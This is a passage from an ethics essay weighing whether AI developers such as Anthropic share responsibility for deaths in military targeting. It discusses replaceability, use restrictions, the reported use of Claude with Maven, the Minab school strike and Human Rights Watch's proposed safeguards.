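Replaceability also weakens the case for selling. If another supplier would provide the same software, the civilians it might spare would be spared without this company's sale. A company that avoids blame for the deaths by saying a rival would have sold the software therefore cannot take credit for the lives the software saves.

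The third premise conflicts with ordinary ideas of responsibility. If ten people are willing to drive a bank robber's getaway car, the one who does is still an accomplice. Lepora and Goodin's definition covers contributions that could have caused the wrong, so a contributor is complicit even if someone else would have taken their place. If every supplier decides to supply because others would, all of them will, just as Shevlane and Dafoe's laboratories all publish.

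### Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides on strikes

A company can also supply a product but restrict its use. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about such restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A strict limit is easier to defend for surveillance, where even correctly identifying someone can do harm, than for weapons, where better identification can spare some people.

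A limit on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, leaves a large gap because it does not cover decision-support systems. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says that American forces in Iran reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would permit this use.

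Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes, and reported not knowing what role, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of the school at Minab, according to The Next Web. Admiral Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". As a defence of the developer, this amounts to an argument:

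1. A human decides on every strike.
2. The person who decides is responsible for the strike.
3. Therefore the developer is not.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because several people can be responsible for the same death. The first premise may also be true in form only. Devitt (2022), who studies human-AI teams in war, argues that people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to choose. A system that controls what an officer sees, and how quickly the officer must act, makes all three conditions harder to meet. Devitt warns that society may punish the operators while those who built and deployed the system face little accountability.

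In the experiments, Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve targets that the software had proposed, which is evidence against the idea that officers simply obey it. Human Rights Watch's point about speed still applies. A force that chooses a faster method can't use the lack of time to excuse skipped precautions, and a developer that sells the faster method has contributed to that lack of time.

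By Lepora and Goodin's standard, Amodei's uncertainty about Minab is a defence only if he could not reasonably have known. Military secrecy may prevent a supplier from finding out what its model did, but the supplier can ask for access to strike reviews before signing a contract. Without that access, it cannot check whether its limits are working or judge its own part in a disaster.

The effect of a developer's limits also depends on its competitors, because a customer it refuses can switch to a rival that accepts the use, as the Pentagon did in 2018. The refusal then protects the company's integrity and may delay the use, but a lasting restriction would need other developers to adopt it or a government to impose it.

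### The human cost of refusing

People who want armed forces to have better AI can turn the question of responsibility around:

1. Many civilians die because attackers lack information that AI could provide.
2. Armed forces will fight whether or not they have it.
3. Therefore a company that refuses to supply it lets people die whom it could have saved.

CNA's incident records support the first premise, and Devitt agrees that well-designed human-AI teams could make it easier to protect civilians. But the argument depends on the software working that way in practice, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The second premise also doesn't account for the extra strikes that faster targeting makes possible. Even if both premises hold, refusing only allows deaths that the attackers cause, and many people would judge that less harshly than contributing to them. The argument is strongest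 for a product that can only spare people, such as one that searches for hospitals near a target.

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until certain safeguards exist:

1. The law requires attackers to foresee the effects of the means they use.
2. Nobody can yet test these AI systems well enough to foresee how they will behave in a particular battle.
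3. Therefore armed forces should not base targeting decisions on them for now.

The safeguards include predictable, traceable systems and a pace slow enough for people to think. The organisation also rejects testing a system in war to improve it, because the mistakes would harm civilians.

A critic can reply that the older methods are unpredictable too. Human reviewers had already failed several times to catch that the Minab school's record was outdated. Supporting the second premise therefore requires comparing AI with the process it would replace, using the same targets and review time.

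Human Rights Watch's wording may allow software that can only reject targets, since it would not be the basis for choosing them. Such software could save people without adding names to a list, and a company could offer it while refusing to build a tool that proposes targets. But it could still increase the number of strikes if commanders started approving doubtful targets because the software had not rejected them.
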